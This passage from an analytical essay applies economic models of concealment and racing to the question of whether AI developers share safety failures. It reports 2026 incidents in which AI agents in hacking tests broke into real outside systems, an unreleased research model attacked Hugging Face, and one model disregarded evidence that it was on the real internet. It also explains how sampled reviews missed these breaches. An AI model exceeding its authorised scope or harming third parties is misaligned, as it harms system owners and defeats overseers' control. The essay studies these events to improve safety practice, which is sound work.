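| Anthropic's breaches from January and April | Irregular's for Google, Meta and OpenAI, around May | Contradicted | Shown | Shown |
| OpenAI's compromised internal service, found on 5 July | Anthropic's, until 23 July | Shown | Unknown | Shown, for more serious news |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, known on 20 July | AISI's, from 25 July | Shown | Contradicted | Contradicted |
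| Anthropic's breaches, found on 24 July | AISI's, from 25 July | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first pair looks most like a rival repeating a hidden failure, because the same fault recurred at one developer after another. Irregular disabled the affected exercise promptly when it heard of the fault in July, so it would probably have done the same in the spring if it had known then. But Anthropic states that neither company knew of the open connection until July. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but the claim is easier to believe because Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search and found it in August, while collecting records for METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and employees for at least eight weeks, which could allow METR to test the claim.

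In the second pair, OpenAI did know something useful. By 5 July it had found that its agents could take over part of its own network, but it told the public nothing for 16 days. It may have told other members of the Frontier Model Forum in confidence. Anthropic's response to the later announcement suggests that it would have taken a warning seriously, although an attack on another company is more alarming than a compromised internal service. But Anthropic is not known to have repeated the failure after OpenAI could have warned it. Anthropic dates the earliest of the three incidents it reported in July to April and has not placed any of them after 5 July. An earlier warning might have helped it find the breaches, and tell the victims, about two weeks sooner.

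AISI's test, which started four days after OpenAI's public announcement, shows that a tester may go ahead even after hearing of a rival's failure. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools as a real attacker would, and disabled the filters that block hacking. It counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was among the models that took unauthorised actions. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, so it had taken some care. But it had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which it now considers a possible cause of the events.

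The gap in the fourth pair is one day. Anthropic had found its breaches on 24 July, and Mythos 5 had caused one of them. If AISI had known this, it might have reconsidered testing the same model, even though the news from OpenAI had not stopped it. Anthropic reports telling Irregular and the victims before 30 July but does not mention telling AISI. Even if AISI heard nothing, a six-day delay while a company investigates is hard to compare with the deliberate secrecy of Akcigit and Liu's firms, and AISI is not Anthropic's competitor.

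None of the four pairs meets all three conditions. The Medicare and German cases could still change this, because it is not clear when OpenAI's staff learned of either.

### Why nobody noticed

Two simpler explanations fit the Irregular cases better. The fault may have lasted from January to July because nobody noticed the breaches, and it may have appeared at all four developers because they relied on the same contractor. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires anyone to have wanted secrecy.

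The breaches were so rare that a review of sampled transcripts could easily miss them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a test, and a random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security software is little help because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious.

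Haste probably contributed. Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations, so it has little time to learn from one before starting the next, as in the London antibody trial of 2006. Anthropic accepts that either company could have found the problem sooner by checking the internet connection beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran.

A rule requiring developers to share known failures would not have helped while the failures were unknown. Irregular was better placed than any developer to spot the pattern, since it ran the tests for all four. Requiring Irregular to check its own records would have done more good than requiring its clients to talk to each other.

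The attack on Hugging Face needs a different explanation. OpenAI's staff had noticed the warning signs, but the company failed to tell the people who could have stopped the tests what those signs meant.

### What changed after the disclosures

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that a rival's news changes conduct. It began two days after OpenAI's announcement, before Anthropic knew of any breach of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also credits the announcement with showing the need to strengthen the isolated environments where it runs tests. Anthropic later used details OpenAI had published about the attack to build simulations for its own models, which it could not have done from a bare statement that something had gone wrong.

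After finding the January incident, Anthropic expanded its review. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case of similar severity.

Both companies also paused some of their work. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its internal ones, and halted its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some other training for two weeks.

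When Anthropic resumed outside tests, it asked testers to keep models off the internet by default, verify this before every test and monitor each run as it happened. OpenAI promised similar limits on network access. It will also alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and automatically pause work if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop.

These pauses and rules are weaker evidence about the effect of a rival's news, because each company adopted them after breaches of its own. Political pressure was also growing. For example, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had already begun some of its security work in April, months before it knew of any breach, in an effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

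Competitors also have to allow for errors in early reports. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had apparently taken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had revised that view, having found that Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A competitor that relied on the July account might have repaired its test environments without checking whether its own models would behave the same way.

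## How far the models apply to AI developers

Economists designed most models of concealment with drug companies, inventors or research partners in mind. AI developers only partly resemble these groups, and one developer can be in several of their situations at once. It may race a competitor to release a product while hoping that competitor does not cause an accident that damages the whole industry.

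### Which assumptions hold

Payoff rivalry exists among AI developers, who compete for customers, staff and investment. But several companies can sell similar models at the same time, so the first to succeed does not take everything, unlike the winner of Akcigit and Liu's race. Developers also have a common interest in avoiding disasters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but a disaster ends the profits of both. Such a firm may gain if its rival wastes a year on a dead end, but not if the rival repeats a dangerous mistake.

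Competitors can see a release but not an internal training run, and they seldom know which safety methods a developer is trying. Most research decisions are therefore hidden, as in Akcigit and Liu's model. Renault and colleagues found that privacy encourages experimentation, but their result depends on players seeing whether others continue, so it applies mainly to public decisions. For example, if a company keeps selling an agent that can act on the internet, competitors may infer that it has found a way to make the agent safe.

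Developers can usually reverse their research decisions. Anthropic resumed its outside cybersecurity tests after suspending them, whereas the firms in Murto and Välimäki's model can never return once they exit. A few choices are permanent, such as publishing a model's weights, which anyone can then copy. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm that has stopped is worse off the longer its rival continues, and in one equilibrium both race forever. Developers might therefore accept a temporary pause more readily than a permanent halt.

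Most of the models assume that one success proves an option is good, which fits safety work badly. One breach can prove that a test environment is unsafe, but no number of clean runs proves that it is safe. After 1,000 clean runs, a breach rate of one in 334 would still be consistent with the record at the usual 5% level. Models in which bad news is conclusive, such as that of Bobtcheff and colleagues, fit better. Even then, a method that fails on one company's AI model may work on another's, so a second attempt is not always a waste.

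Most of the models also leave out harm to outsiders, such as the owners of the systems that AI agents broke into in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is hard to trace to its source.

| Situation | Closest model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals secretly try the same profitable method, and one finds that it fails | Akcigit and Liu | Dead-end duplication |
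| Rivals see each other continue, but not the results | Renault and colleagues | Experimentation close to or above what is best for the players |
| A safety method would help everyone, and nobody sees how hard the others are working on it | Bonatti and Hörner | Too little safety work, done too late |
| Rivals race to release a product, and any of them may privately find a fault | Bobtcheff and colleagues | Publishing faults brings releases forward |
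| Rivals publish all their safety tests | Keller and colleagues | Each developer leaves testing to the others |

Failed safety methods fit none of these cases well, because developers often gain little from a rival's wasted safety research. Failures may then go unpublished more because of the effort of writing them up than because of any advantage from hiding them.

### When other people bear the harm

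The models define the efficient amount of experimentation by the experimenters' payoffs alone. Counting harm to other people would lower it. In the benchmark's two-firm example, a planner runs a sixth experiment because it brings the firms 0.40 more than it costs. If each experiment also caused expected damage of 0.45 to other people, the planner would stop after five, the number the firms run when results are public. The extra experiments that secrecy encourages would then do more harm than good. Benefits to other people would raise the efficient number.

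Harm to outsiders also makes disclosure more valuable. Suppose five developers each plan one trial of a new procedure, such as giving agents access to an internal network. The procedure is unsafe with probability 0.3. If it is unsafe, each trial has a 10% chance of harming outsiders and always reveals the fault to the developer that runs it.

If the developers conceal what they find, all five run the trial, and the expected number of harms is 5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.15. If they act in turn and disclose, only the first runs an unsafe trial, and the expected number is 0.03. If all five act at once, disclosure comes too late to prevent anything, and the expected number is again 0.15. Irregular's tests for Google, Meta and OpenAI probably all took place around May 2026, so even a prompt report might have come too late for some of them.

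A developer cannot disclose a fault that it has not noticed. The next table shows what happens if an unsafe trial does not always reveal the fault and the developers, acting in turn, disclose every fault they find.

| Chance that an unsafe trial reveals the fault | Expected harms with disclosure | Increase in unsafe procedures tried that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 5 times as many |
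| 50% | 0.058 | 2.6 times as many |
| 10%, because developers notice only actual harm | 0.123 | 1.2 times as many |

The last column matters because disclosure saves developers time and money, which they may spend on trying other procedures. If every fault comes to light, disclosure helps unless developers try five times as many unsafe procedures as before, which seems unlikely. If they notice a fault only when it harms someone, a 22% increase in unsafe procedures is enough to cancel the benefit.

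What developers will do with the savings is hard to predict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is reverses when the market exceeds a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

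### What rivals learn about each other's progress

A report of a failure can also reveal how advanced a developer is. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, its competitors learned something about what its agents could do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams.

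With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1+e), up to the maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead, again up to 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), wide range of capability (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
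| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), narrow range (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

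The team with the highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, two states compete for a military technology, and state i beats state j with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level, e is the base of natural logarithms, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that value, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety to move ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. If cutting corners gains less than this, publicity is safer, because states that are far apart see little point in competing.

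Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This is closer to AI development, where any company's test can harm outsiders. Each state then invests less in safety because it bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Their formula implies that safety investment falls by 45% if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, neither knows its own capability, and a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster (0.9 on the scale of enmity).

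The information in both models is about capability, so neither is a direct argument against reporting failures. A warning about a dangerous procedure instead gives a rival a reason to be more careful. But some failures reveal both a danger and a capability. A developer can describe a misconfigured test without revealing much about its AI model, but that would be harder with an agent's escape from a well-built test.

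*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. A report that a rival has developed unsafely might therefore encourage others to do the same. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive.

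Knowing a rival's progress can also support restraint. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time. The two firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research, and each can start racing if it sees the other break the agreement. This arrangement is weakened because a firm can race in secret until it deploys the result.

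Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and cuts its rival's by about 10%, safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that if this risk is below 5% a year, restraint fails however soon firms deploy their models after developing them. At 5.5%, restraint can last only if firms deploy within five months, and at 7.5%, only if they deploy within 32 months. At 10% or more, it can last however long they take to deploy.

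Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company, such as METR's, could in effect shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. Their model assumes that the firms agree on how far safety research has advanced, and that an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face contradicts the second assumption, since an unreleased research model was largely responsible. The firms in their model also count only their own losses from a disaster, and could sustain restraint more easily if they counted everyone's.

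### The case for sharing failures

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that developers who tell each other about incidents and near misses learn faster and avoid repeating mistakes. He also favours exchanging safety methods to reduce redundant work and raise the industry's minimum standard. The five-developer example supports him when faults are easy to recognise and developers do not all act at once. Incident reporting limits further harm and helps to identify weak controls but, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, it does not prevent the original hazard.

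Sharing failed safety methods could also make restraint easier by speeding up safety research. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety research advanced at 60% of a racing firm's speed instead of 50%, the lowest annual risk at which firms could sustain restraint would fall from 5% to 4%. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so it is an open question whether disclosure would raise it this much.

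Developers who fear lawsuits may still prefer silence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers, and cites nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. This would do little to reassure a developer whose report would show that it had been careless.

### Free-riding on other developers' tests

If developers expect to hear about each other's faults, they may stop looking for their own. Suppose five developers plan to use a procedure that has a 30% chance of being faulty. Each can pay $1 million for a test that would certainly find the fault, and an undetected fault would cost each of them $4 million. If none of them expects to hear from the others, the test is worth $1.2 million to each, so all five run it.

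If the five developers share their results, each would rather let another pay for the test. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each has only a 4.5% chance of running the test, and there is an 80% chance that nobody does. Outsiders would then be less safe than if the developers kept their results secret.

Developers could avoid this by assigning the test to one of them and splitting the cost, which would save $4 million without losing any information. A regulator could also require every developer to run a minimum set of tests. The delayed reports that Heidhues and colleagues propose would be a poor solution here. Developers would keep testing if they heard nothing until an agreed date, but faults that one developer had already found could harm outsiders in the meantime.

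Outsiders can benefit when developers wait for someone else to go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experience. They treat this delay as a loss relative to the firms' maximum joint profit. But if the experiment is a risky deployment, waiting makes developers act in turn, and disclosure prevents the most harm when they do. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can cause premature deployment, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Similar technologies are also more likely to share a fault, so the developers who could learn most from each other may be the least willing to wait.

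### Helping reckless rivals

A careless developer might use a competitor's failure report to fix the fault holding back its own product. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine a related danger between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If hostility between the states is moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Information that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology sooner.

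This objection is stronger against sharing solutions than against sharing warnings, because a warning need not explain how to make a procedure work. A rival that heeds the warning does less harm, and one that ignores it would probably have tried the procedure anyway.

A leader could also ask for something in return for sharing its discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides. AI developers would also have to verify that the laggard was not pursuing the technology in private.

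*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a central organisation for sharing security information, with anonymous reports and limits on who can read them. Access limits could stop careless developers from seeing the reports, though those developers may need the warnings most. Anonymity would offer less protection, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one sent a report.

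### Misreading silence

Once developers start to share failures, a competitor may take silence as a sign that a procedure is safe. Suppose again that the procedure is unsafe with probability 0.3, and another developer has tried it and would have noticed any fault. If developers report every fault, silence means that the procedure is safe. If they report only half, there is still an 18% chance that it is unsafe. If there is also only a 50% chance that the other developer tried the procedure, the chance that it is unsafe rises to 24%. A developer that skipped its own tests because it had heard nothing could then be worse off than if nobody had promised to share.

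Silence can also make a rival seem more dangerous than it is. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but did not prove how many it had. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that American officials overestimated the number and hurried to build their own. By 1961, when the officials discovered their mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

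Developers could reduce both errors by reporting which tests they had run, including those that found nothing. Competitors could then tell a clean result from a missing one, much as a clinical trial register shows which trials still lack results. But a list of tests may reveal what a company plans to build, so developers would have more commercial reason to resist publishing it than to resist reporting an accident that is already public.
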